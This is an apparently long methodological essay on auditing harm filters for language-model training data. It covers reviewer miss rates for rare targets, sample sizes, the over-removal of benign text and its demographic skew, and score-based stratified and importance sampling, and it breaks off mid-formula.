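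Raw agreement is a poor measure of reviewer reliability when the target is rare, because two readers who never flag anything agree on every document. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators checked 50 news articles for appeals to popularity. One marked three articles and the other four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50, or 90%. These counts imply that they marked only one article in common, and kappa was 0.23. An audit report should therefore give the number of documents each reader flagged and the number both flagged.

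### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who found that misses in a simulated baggage search rose from 7% to 30% when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. People miss even more when targets are rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

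Professionals have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These are the worst rates on record, not typical ones, and some of the misses were due to difficult images.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items hardly changed. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift is probably too high, though the direction was very consistent. This is fairly good news for an auditor, because making readers less reluctant is easier than making them more perceptive.

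Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 short proposals for scientific studies. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%, and those students began to reject the kind of ambiguous proposals they had earlier approved. In a similar experiment with coloured dots, people's judgments still drifted when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

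Feedback seems to determine which way people's judgments drift. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who sort items without learning whether they were right tend to widen a category as its members become rare, while people who get feedback after each item become more reluctant to use the category. In search tasks, withholding feedback usually removes the reluctance without causing the opposite drift. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on images of cancerous and normal blood cells. With feedback, both groups called fewer cells cancerous when cancer was rare, and without it neither group shifted significantly.

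An audit can easily cause this kind of drift if readers start with the discarded pile, where 11% to 44% of documents may be harmful, and then move to the retained pile, where the harmful share is several hundred times lower. Mixing documents from both piles in one stream, without telling readers which pile each came from, avoids the sudden drop.

### From images to web pages

Most of this evidence comes from people who searched pictures for a few seconds, often for a letter T among Ls. Reading is slower and involves more thought, but a reader can also give up early by skimming the first paragraph of a long page and approving the rest unread. The effect does occur with text in at least one setting, a simulated office job with 300 emails, where people missed a larger share of malicious messages when these made up 1% of the total than when they made up 5% or 20%. The proposals in Levari's experiment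 were also text, though only about 25 words long.

Harmful documents are also far rarer in a filtered corpus than targets are in laboratory studies. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected, target prevalence was between 2% and 5%, and few conditions were below 1%. If 0.02% of the documents left after filtering are harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,500 of them has only a 26% chance of encountering a harmful one.

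However, a laboratory method for growing a virus stands out among recipes and football reports much more than a T does among Ls. It stands out less when every document in the retained pile contains fewer than two of the listed technical terms. A sensitivity of 70%, the same as in the 1% baggage search, is a reasonable guess for planning, but the auditor has to measure the actual sensitivity.

### Measuring and reducing the errors

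The cheapest remedy is a written definition with examples of documents that count and documents that don't. In Mendu and colleagues' scheme, a neutral account of extremist violence counts as discussion, while a page that endorses terrorism counts as harmful. Their automatic labeller had the most trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements, so a definition should specify how to label those. For O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, it should also specify whether a news story about a mutated flu virus counts, and whether a lecture that explains a method without giving the quantities does. Writing the definition takes experts a few days. To check whether readers' judgments drift, the auditor can give them the same twenty borderline documents at the start and end of the job.

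Expert adjudication reduces false alarms. Ordinary readers flag anything doubtful, and a specialist decides each flagged case. If the two make independent errors, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Suppose readers have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and the specialist confirms 90% of the real cases they flag and 5% of the false alarms. The combined sensitivity is 63%, and the combined specificity is 99.95%.

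Even that specificity is too low. In 9,200 documents, the specialist would wrongly confirm 4.6 of the 92 false alarms on average, which is more than the four defects allowed. If a second specialist with the same error rates must also agree, the expected number of wrong confirmations falls to 0.23, and the second specialist has only a handful of documents to read. But the combined sensitivity drops to 57%, so the sample has to grow from 9,200 to about 16,200 documents. At ten minutes a case, the first specialist needs about 27 hours for the 162 or so false alarms in the larger sample, which is little time compared with the ordinary reading.

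Having a second person read every document helps less than it seems to, and it is usually better to read new documents instead. If two readers each have a sensitivity of 70%, make independent errors, and can each raise a flag, together they catch 91% of the harmful documents. But their errors are rarely independent. Suppose 60% of the harmful documents are obvious and each reader catches 95% of those, while the other 40% are subtle and each reader catches 32.5%. Each reader still catches 70% overall, but the two together catch only 82%. Reading 10,000 documents once is then equivalent to 7,000 perfect readings, while reading 5,000 documents twice is equivalent to between 4,100 and 4,550. *SalamahBench* used a sensible compromise, in which two annotators first labelled 500 prompts and, once they had agreed well on those, one annotator labelled each of the remaining 10,254.

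A majority vote can miss more than a single reader does. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed how students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the majority vote of seven students missed more. If three independent readers each catch a share Se of the harmful documents, their majority vote catches Se³ + 3Se²(1 − Se), which is less than Se whenever Se is below 50%. An audit should therefore send a document to an expert if any reader flags it.

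None of these steps measures the readers' sensitivity, so the auditor also mixes in control documents that experts have already judged harmful and counts how many each reader flags. The controls must resemble the harmful documents that the filter missed, because obvious weapons papers would make the readers look better than they are.

O'Brien and colleagues already have documents that could serve as controls. Their keyword list missed about 190 of the 10,809 harmful documents in its test set, and those 190 are the nearest available match to the harmful text in the retained documents. About two thirds of the harmful test documents are papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so the controls probably won't all look like science papers. Experts should read them first, because a rewritten paper may have lost its harmful content.

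If readers flag 133 of the 190 controls, their sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 76%. A cautious auditor uses 63%, and a clean sample then limits the harmful rate to about 4.8/n. The total risk of error is at most 7.5%, because the 2.5% chance that the sensitivity is below 63% adds to the 5% in the rule of three. Comparing readers requires all of them to see the same controls. If six readers share 9,200 documents, controls would then make up 11% of what each one reads.

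Raising the share of harmful documents should also make readers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of the displays. The team added 50 displays with feedback to the 250 real ones. Some students saw the added displays scattered among the real ones, all with a target, and others saw them in a single block, half with a target. Both methods raised detection in the real displays and left false alarms below 2.2%. In a further experiment with two targets, detection improved mainly for the one that the added displays showed more often. Controls about viruses may therefore do little to help a reader notice a nerve agent. Many countries require airports to use a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

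*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of using the same number of readings on simplified images, with less encouraging results. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and added images with known targets raised the target rate from 4% to 44%. The second method found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and it did not convincingly improve people's ability to distinguish images with targets from those without. With letters as targets, it also increased the time people took to declare an image empty from 13.5 to 23 seconds. Each of the two experiments had only seven pairs of searchers. More false alarms are acceptable in an audit with expert adjudication, but the budget has to allow for slower reading.

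Epping and colleagues asked 290 people on a commercial labelling platform to look for cancerous cells in images. A third of the images had known answers, which people saw immediately, and a fifth of the rest showed a cancerous cell. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also helped. When a fifth of the known images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancers. Combining their probabilities and then correcting them against the known images reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%. Nine readings per document would be far too many for a corpus, but one reader can give a score from 0 to 100 as easily as a yes or no, and the auditor can send every document that scores above 10 to an expert.

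An auditor who uses controls to measure sensitivity should wait until the end of the day, or longer, before telling readers which controls they missed. Readers who were told immediately would learn what a control looks like. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that waiting does little harm, since the benefit came from seeing more targets and not from the feedback.

### How many documents a person can read

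Documents in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues average about 1,220 tokens, or roughly 900 words. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, so an average document takes 3.8 minutes and a reader finishes 15 or 16 an hour. A reader who spends 1,500 hours a year reading would finish about 23,000 documents.

Skimming 9,200 documents at one minute each takes 153 hours, and reading them in full takes about 590. Stopping at the first harmful passage saves almost no time, because nearly every document is harmless and has to be read to the end. Technical papers take longer per word. Checking 9,200 passages of 200 tokens instead would take about 100 hours, but it would estimate the share of passages that are harmful, not the share of documents.

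The raters who scored proposals for Levari's team provide a rough check on the reading speed. They took an average of 16 minutes to read and rate 76 proposals of about 25 words each, or 120 words a minute. Reading the text alone at normal speed would have taken eight minutes, which leaves about six seconds for each decision, little compared with the time it takes to read a 900-word page. The fastest rater finished in just over three minutes, at about 600 words a minute, so an auditor should record how long each document stays on the screen.

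Lawyers who review documents for court cases are often expected to get through around 50 an hour, three times the rate for full reading. They can do this because many of the documents are short emails, and because they can skip much of the text once they know what a document is about. Social media moderators work even faster, since a post may be a sentence or a single image. Reviewers who have to read whole web pages can't realistically match either pace.

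Skimming can still be the better use of time. The limit from a clean sample tightens as the number of documents multiplied by the sensitivity increases. In 100 hours, someone who reads in full and catches 90% of the harm does the equivalent of 1,400 perfect readings, while someone who skims at one minute per document and catches 50% does the equivalent of 3,000. But skimmers mainly miss single harmful paragraphs in long, harmless pages, so the controls must include enough of those. For harm that can fit in one paragraph, such as a laboratory method, full reading is safer.

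Pay varies widely. Levari's team paid the online raters $1 each, or less than $4 an hour, and Chen and Howe paid their participants $15 each. The platform in Epping's experiment gave prizes of $1 to $30 to the top twelve people in each contest and nothing to the others. Rates like these suit short tasks better than weeks of careful reading. If, for illustration, an ordinary reader costs $25 an hour and a specialist $100, reading one document in full costs about $1.60 or $6.40 respectively. Any gap of that size favours using ordinary readers for the sample and specialists for the flagged documents.

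### Who may read, and for how long

Reading the retained documents is mostly dull because so few are harmful. A sample of 9,200 contains about two harmful documents at the tolerable rate and nine at the rejectable rate, and readers see far more harm in the controls. Readers lose concentration during such work, so four hours of reading a day is a more sensible limit than six or seven. Each reader would then finish about 62 documents a day, or 15,000 a year instead of 23,000, and six readers would need five weeks to read the sample.

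The discarded pile can be much more distressing. If 44% of the documents discarded by a filter for violent or sexual text are actually harmful, a reader sees about seven harmful documents an hour, or 28 in a four-hour day. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who said that such work had damaged their mental health. An auditor should tell readers beforehand what they will see, let them skip documents without giving a reason, rotate readers between the piles and pay for counselling. Skipped documents must go to another reader, because dropping them would remove the worst text from the sample.

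For hazardous knowledge, the limit is the number of people the developer can trust to read it. If three vetted biologists can each spare ten hours a week, they would need about 20 weeks to read 9,200 documents in full, but in the first week they could settle the 100 or so flags from ordinary readers. The ordinary readers would see a few hazardous pages from the retained pile, but anyone could already find those pages on the web. The controls are as sensitive as the discarded pile, so everyone who reads either should be vetted and work in a secure room. Images or text that are illegal to possess should never reach a reader. Software has to remove known items before anyone draws the sample, and readers need a written procedure for reporting any that remain.

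## Auditing the discarded documents

Readers need far fewer documents to measure over-removal than to measure residual harm, because wrongly removed documents are common in the discarded pile. To estimate an over-removal rate u to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² · u(1 − u) / e²

documents. The result is largest when u is 50%, so an auditor who has no idea of the rate can plan for that. A margin of five percentage points then takes 385 documents, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600. At the full reading speed of 3.8 minutes per document, 385 documents take about 24 hours, or rather more if discarded documents are longer than average. For comparison, estimating a residual-harm rate of 0.08% to within a tenth of its value would take about 480,000 documents. The same relative accuracy for an over-removal rate of 56% takes about 300.

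In the example corpus, reading 385 discarded documents would be enough to tell whether the strong filter's precision is 44%, as on the test set, or 11.4%, as Llama's labels suggest. Readers would find about 216 harmless documents in the first case and 341 in the second. They could use the same sample to check the separate limit for harmless biology and medicine, because it would contain about 23 such documents at the tolerable rate of 6% and 69 at the rejectable rate of 18%.

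Reader errors also matter less here, but they can make the filter look worse than it is. When a reader fails to recognise a harmful document, the auditor counts it as wrongly removed. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, readers would report an over-removal rate of 69% when the true rate is 56%. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this well, although it is useless when harm is rare. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 98% instead of 99%, the corrected rate moves by less than a point. The assumed sensitivity matters more, since assuming values from 63% to 76% gives corrected rates from 51% to 60%.

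### From the over-removal rate to benign loss

Write D for the number of discarded documents, K for the number retained and r for the residual-harm rate. The benign loss is then

b = uD / (uD + (1 − r)K).

If the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues has a precision of 44%, it removed 19.3 million harmless documents, a benign loss of 4.9%. The residual-harm rate has almost no effect on this figure, which would still be 4.9% if 1% of the retained documents were harmful. An auditor can therefore estimate benign loss before reading the much larger sample of retained documents. If the auditor reads 385 discarded documents and finds 216 harmless, the 95% interval is 17.6 to 21.1 million harmless documents removed, or a benign loss of 4.5% to 5.3%.

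An audit report should give both the over-removal rate and the benign loss. O'Brien and colleagues also built a much looser filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining corpus. At an over-removal rate of 56%, its benign loss would be about 0.5%, compared with 4.9% for the strong filter. Even if every removal were a mistake, the loss would be below 1%.

### Whose text disappears

A benign loss of 5% is probably tolerable if it falls evenly across the corpus, but there is good evidence that filters for offensive text remove some kinds of benign text more than others. The best-known case is C4, a web corpus that Google used to train its T5 models. Its makers removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4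 with a version made without the list.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word, so counting documents can greatly understate how much text was lost. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some documents in these other groups may have been hateful, but if all were harmless, the over-removal rate was 69% and the benign loss was a little over 5% of all documents.

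They then used software trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up so little of the corpus that a random sample of 385 removed documents would have included two or three examples, too few to reveal this disparity.

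These removal rates may include documents that were rightly removed. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. If they read 50 for each word, the 95% intervals are 13% to 35% and 24% to 50%. They didn't read samples by dialect, so nobody knows how many of the removed documents in African American English were harmless. The dialect software may also have mistaken some pornographic pages for African American English, since it was trained on tweets.

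Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used software to find the names of people in them. They matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people with recorded gender and origin, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions that disappeared:

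| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
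| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

With each of the five harm filters, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share. The difference is too large to be chance for the C4 list, but for Perspective it is about five mentions per sample. The pattern partly reflects the filters' purpose. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the group's most common occupations. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad.

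The two quality filters remove documents that don't resemble a set of good ones. They removed far more text than the harm filters did, but they were poor at removing the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. The Reddit version kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones.

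None of these counts shows how many removals were mistakes, because nobody read the sentences to produce them. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This percentage can't be applied to the whole corpus, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

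The same study compared flag rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The C4 list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, while Hatebase flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people. The C4 list also flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. That rate could come from a few sites with many near-identical pages. The study's intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they wouldn't reflect this duplication.

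### How many documents a group comparison needs

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of harmless documents overall, and an auditor wants to know whether it removes 10% in one dialect, group or subject. A gap of this size is realistic. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated the same image-generator prompts into several dialects and found that one text filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32% in African American English. The rate hardly changed in Indian English and fell in Jamaican English.

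Readers sample random documents of the chosen group from the original corpus, including both those the filter kept and those it removed, and set aside the harmful ones. Among 300 harmless documents, the filter will have removed about 15 (5%) if it treats the group like the rest of the corpus and about 30 (10%) if it removes them at twice the rate. If the auditor reports a disparity when 22 or more were removed, the risk of reporting one that doesn't exist and the risk of missing a real doubling are both about 5%. Smaller disparities take much more reading, with about 1,000 harmless documents needed to detect a removal rate of 7.5% and about 5,600 to detect 6%.

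An auditor who tests 20 groups this way has a 64% chance of wrongly accusing the filter at least once. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a stricter threshold, and so a larger sample, for every group:

| Groups compared | Harmless documents per group | Total | Time at full reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 19 hours |
| 5 | 425 | 2,125 | 135 hours |
| 10 | 470 | 4,700 | 298 hours |
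| 20 | 525 | 10,500 | 665 hours |

Most of the growth comes from the number of groups, which rises quickly when categories are combined. Five genders and 17 world regions make 85 groups. Stranisci and colleagues used a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported and is a sensible choice for a first screening. They also left out any region with fewer than 50 sentences. Fifty is enough to detect the very large differences they found, but an audit of 50 harmless documents would detect a doubling from 5% to 10% only 38% of the time.

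Rare groups are the main difficulty. Dodge and colleagues' figures imply that African American English made up about 0.11% of C4 before the word-list filter was applied, so readers would have to go through some 270,000 random documents to find 300 in that dialect. Software therefore has to find candidate documents for them to read.

Once software can identify a group's documents, people need to read only a sample of those the filter removed. The developer already knows which documents were removed, so a program can count the group's removals across the whole corpus. If a group loses 42% of its documents and readers find that 60 of 100 sampled removals are harmless, the filter wrongly removed between 21% and 29% of the group's documents. At 100 readings per group, auditing 20 groups takes 2,000 readings instead of 10,500. The result depends on how accurately the software identifies the group,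 so readers should also check a sample of its labels.

### Sampling by rule and hiding the pile

From a single over-removal rate, the developer can learn that something is wrong but not what to fix. The filter should therefore record which keyword or score caused each removal, and the auditor should sample documents separately for each cause. The phrase "married to" was among the five Hatebase entries that matched most often in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples. If readers check 30 documents removed by a phrase like this and find all of them harmless, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the phrase's removals are mistakes, and the developer can delete it from the list.

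O'Brien and colleagues' examples suggest where to look for mistakes in their corpora. Besides pandemic news, the documents probably removed by mistake included most of the StackExchange pages they examined, such as one on protecting software from reverse engineering. They trained their classifier only on English and suspect that it struggled with translation exercises. Their strong filter removes a document only if it contains at least two listed terms, so the most useful check on any term is to count how many documents would return to training if that term were dropped from the list.

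An auditor who samples by cause of removal must weight each result by that cause's share of the discarded documents. Suppose pandemic terms cause 40% of removals, and 95% of those removals are wrong, compared with 30% of all other removals. The over-removal rate is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 30% = 56%. An auditor who read 200 documents of each kind and pooled the results without weighting them would report 62.5%.

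Mixing both piles in one stream keeps readers' judgments from drifting. It also removes a bias, because a reader who knows that the filter removed a page will look for a reason and can usually find one in a long page about medicine. The auditor should therefore also hide the classifier's score and the matched keywords. Adding 385 discarded documents to the 9,200 from the retained pile makes the source hard to guess. At 44% precision, about 170 of the added documents will be harmful, which should help keep readers alert. If only a few vetted people may see the discarded documents, the auditor can give them an equal number from each pile.

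The form should have separate questions for whether the document is harmful under the written definition and, if it isn't, whether it is worth training on. Many harmless documents are spam, and nothing useful is lost by removing them. Stranisci and colleagues asked their students what harm could follow from keeping each sentence and what harm could follow from removing it. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a description of how warts are examined.

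The over-removal rate should depend only on the first question. Otherwise a developer could excuse almost any mistake by calling the lost text poor. Judgements of quality are also a weak guide to what helps a model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* examines filters that keep the documents most similar to a small high-quality set. Training on the documents these filters kept improved performance on downstream tasks but did not necessarily make the model better at predicting the high-quality text. O'Brien and colleagues took their web pages from a collection that others had already filtered for quality, so the 19.3 million lost documents would be hard to dismiss as junk.

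### When benchmark scores hold

A developer may reply that over-removal does no damage if the model's benchmark scores don't fall. Some evidence supports this. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered scores by half a point on average, and Anthropic found no significant drop on code, prose or MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Ordinary web text is also easy to replace.

But these tests cover few subjects, and averaging makes a loss in one subject look small. The other three tests in O'Brien and colleagues' average measure how well a model answers questions about everyday physical tasks, predicts the last word of a passage and picks the likely continuation of an ordinary scene. None would show that a model had become worse at African American English or sex education. Even within MMLU, if scores on four biology-related subjects fell by 20 points and the rest stayed the same, the average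 across subjects would fall by only 1.4 points. With the strong filter, MMLU fell by 1.7 points, from 44.9% to 43.2%. That drop may be noise or a larger loss in a few subjects, and the average alone can't show which.

Some experiments have found damage concentrated in particular groups or subjects. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and others in which similar filtering made models worse for the communities whose text it removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. Steady benchmark scores are therefore only weak evidence against damage to one group or subject, though they are good evidence against general damage. A more direct test would compare how well models trained with and without the filter predict the harmless texts that readers find among the discarded documents.

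### Keeping what the filter removed

These audits require the developer to keep the discarded documents. Dodge and colleagues could study the C4 word list because they had a version of the corpus made without it, which they published alongside the filtered one. Rebuilding C4 from the original scripts would have cost thousands of dollars. Storage is much cheaper, since the compressed files with and without the word list differ by 75 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The developer should keep each removed document with its source, the version of the filter and the rule that removed it.

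Developers must delete material that is illegal to possess, and privacy laws can entitle people to demand the deletion of their personal data. Documents about hazardous biology may be legal to keep but unwise to leave on an ordinary server. The labelled papers behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter are available only to researchers who apply for access, and a developer can restrict access to the discarded documents in the same way. Where the law allows a delay, the auditor should draw and read the sample before anything is deleted. After deletion, the developer can usually keep each document's hash, length, source and reason for removal, along with any reader's verdict.

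Selective deletion distorts the audit. If the developer of the example corpus deleted five million of the most dangerous documents, the over-removal rate among the remaining documents would rise from 56% to 65%, although the filter had made no more mistakes. An auditor who knows how many documents are missing can still set limits on the original rate, which is 56% if all five million were harmful and 70% if all were harmless. Unless the developer can provide records of why it deleted them, the auditor should report the higher figure, because a developer could otherwise hide the filter's mistakes by deleting the harmless documents it removed.

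## Using classifier scores and language models to reduce the reading

The harmful documents a filter missed probably resemble the ones it caught, so a classifier will tend to score them higher than documents on unrelated topics. Reading only the high-scoring documents can bias an estimate of the rate, as Klie and colleagues warn about automatic error detection in general. Auditors can avoid this bias by sampling at random within each band of scores and weighting the results.

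The retained documents in the example corpus have no scores yet, because the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues scores only documents with two or more listed terms, and their strong filter discards all of those. The developer would have to run the classifier over the 375.4 million retained documents or use a cruder ranking, such as whether a document contains one listed term or none. The developer has to include either ranking in the document list before publishing the list's fingerprint, because a developer who knew the sample could otherwise rearrange the bands to suit the sample.

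### Stratified sampling by score

Each band of scores is a stratum. Write Wᵢ for stratum i's share of the pile, nᵢ for the number of documents people read there and xᵢ for the number they find harmful. The estimated residual-harm rate is

r̂ = Σ Wᵢ · xᵢ / nᵢ.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the scores are, since the weights depend only on the sizes of the strata. Poor scores only make it less precise. If pᵢ is the true harmful share of stratum i, the standard error is

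SE = √( Σ Wᵢ² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ ).

For a fixed total of n readings, the split that minimises this error is the Neyman allocation,

nᵢ = n · Wᵢsᵢ / Σ Wⱼsⱼ, where sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Auditors read more documents from strata that are large or whose documents vary a lot. A stratum in which nearly everything is harmless needs few readings for its size.

Suppose an audit has 10,000 readings, the true residual-harm rate is 0.08%, and the top-scoring 1% of the pile contains nine tenths of the harmful documents. Then 7.2% of the documents in that top 1% are harmful, compared with about one in 12,400 in the rest of the pile. The last column of the table gives the 95% limit on the whole pile's rate if readers find nothing harmful.

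| Readings in the top 1% / the other 99% | Standard error, relative to the true rate | Limit if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|
| No strata, 10,000 at random | 35% | 0.030% |
| 100 / 9,900 (proportional) | 34% | 0.030% |
| 1,000 / 9,000 | 16% | 0.033% |
| 2,250 / 7,750 (Neyman) | 14% | 0.038% |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 16% | 0.059% |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 35% | 0.30% |

The Neyman split is as precise as a random sample of about 60,000 documents, six times the budget. Most of the improvement comes from the first 1,000 readings in the top 1%. Moving another 1,250 readings there lowers the error by only about one percentage point and loosens the limit, so an auditor who wants both an estimate and a guarantee is better off reading 1,000 documents from the top 1% and 9,000 from the rest.

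Proportional allocation, which Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend as a starting point in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, would barely help here. It suits the data they studied, human judgments of language models' answers, where both outcomes are common. In a filtered corpus, a proportional sample puts only 100 readings in the part that contains nearly all the harmful documents.

Their results also show that unequal allocation can increase error. They used automatic scores to set how many answers people should check in each stratum, for 19 question-answering systems. The mean squared error fell by 49.5% for one system and rose by 71.7% for another. In the second case, 23% of the top-scoring answers were wrong, but their scores were close to 1, so the rule cut the number people checked from 25 to five.

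An auditor doesn't know in advance how well the scores rank harm either. If the top 1% contains only half of the harmful documents, a split that assumes it contains nine tenths gives a relative error of 29%. If the scores are useless, the error is 40%, slightly worse than ignoring them. That is a small loss compared with a possible sixfold gain, provided the low-scoring stratum keeps most of the readings. A pilot sample can show how concentrated the harm is, but the auditor should be careful about counting the pilot again in the final estimate. When Liu and colleagues pooled pilot and later readings in the ordinary way, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

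### What low scores can hide

The last column of the table gets worse as more of the reading shifts to the top stratum, because a clean sample from the low-scoring stratum limits its harmful share only to 3 divided by the number of documents read there. With an even split, that limit is 0.06% of a stratum that holds 99% of the pile, or about 220,000 documents. A clean random sample of 10,000 documents from the whole pile would have given a limit of about 113,000. The classifier's low scores don't justify assuming a lower figure, because the audit must also check whether the classifier misses some kinds of harm.

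The standard error can understate the uncertainty here. Under the Neyman split, the 7,750 low-scoring documents contain 0.6 harmful ones on average, so more than half the time readers find none. The formula then puts the uncertainty in that stratum at zero, even though a single harmful document in the sample would have represented about 48,000 others. The auditor should use an exact limit for the low-scoring stratum instead.

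The difference between estimating and certifying is clearer for piles held to a stricter standard. Suppose a pile contains harmful documents at the tolerable rate of 0.02%, concentrated as before, and reviewers read 1,000 documents from the top stratum and 9,000 from the rest. They would typically find 18 harmful documents in the top stratum and none elsewhere. Using the scores reduces the relative standard error of the estimate to about 32%, from 71% for a random sample of the same size. It does not lower the upper limit for the pile at 95% confidence, which is about 0.07%, compared with 0.063% for a random sample of 10,000 with two harmful documents, the number expected at that rate.

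### Importance sampling

Instead of cutting the pile into bands, an auditor can give every document its own chance of selection. This is importance sampling. If πⱼ is the chance of selecting document j on each draw, and yⱼ is 1 for a harmful document and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is

r̂ = Σ (yⱼ / πⱼ) / Σ (1 / πⱼ),

summed over the documents people read. Dividing by πⱼ cancels the extra attention given to suspicious documents.

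*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that every post can be selected. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples weighted by views alone.

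The method becomes imprecise if the weights depend too strongly on the scores. In a simulation with 0.5% violating posts and 10,000 draws, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with the plain score because a few posts with tiny chances of selection dominated every estimate. Degrading the scores widened the intervals by up to 63% but did not bias the estimates.

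Sampling a corpus in proportion to classifier scores is risky because harmful documents can score low. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 retained documents this way, and the average score is 0.01. A harmful document with a score of 0.5 then represents about 750 documents in the pile, while one with a score of 0.001 represents about 375,000. Finding one of these low-scoring documents adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, as much as the whole rejectable rate for specialist knowledge. Finding none is weak evidence, since harm confined to documents with that score could make up 0.3% of the pile and an audit would still miss it one time in 20. Reading a guaranteed number of documents from each score band is easier to plan and explain, and it loses little precision.

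### Correcting a model's labels with human reading

A language model can label a million documents for far less than people can. Its labels contain errors, but a random sample that people also read shows how large those errors are on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Write f for the model's label and y for the reader's, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With N documents labelled by the model and n read by people, the estimate is

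r̂ = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y).

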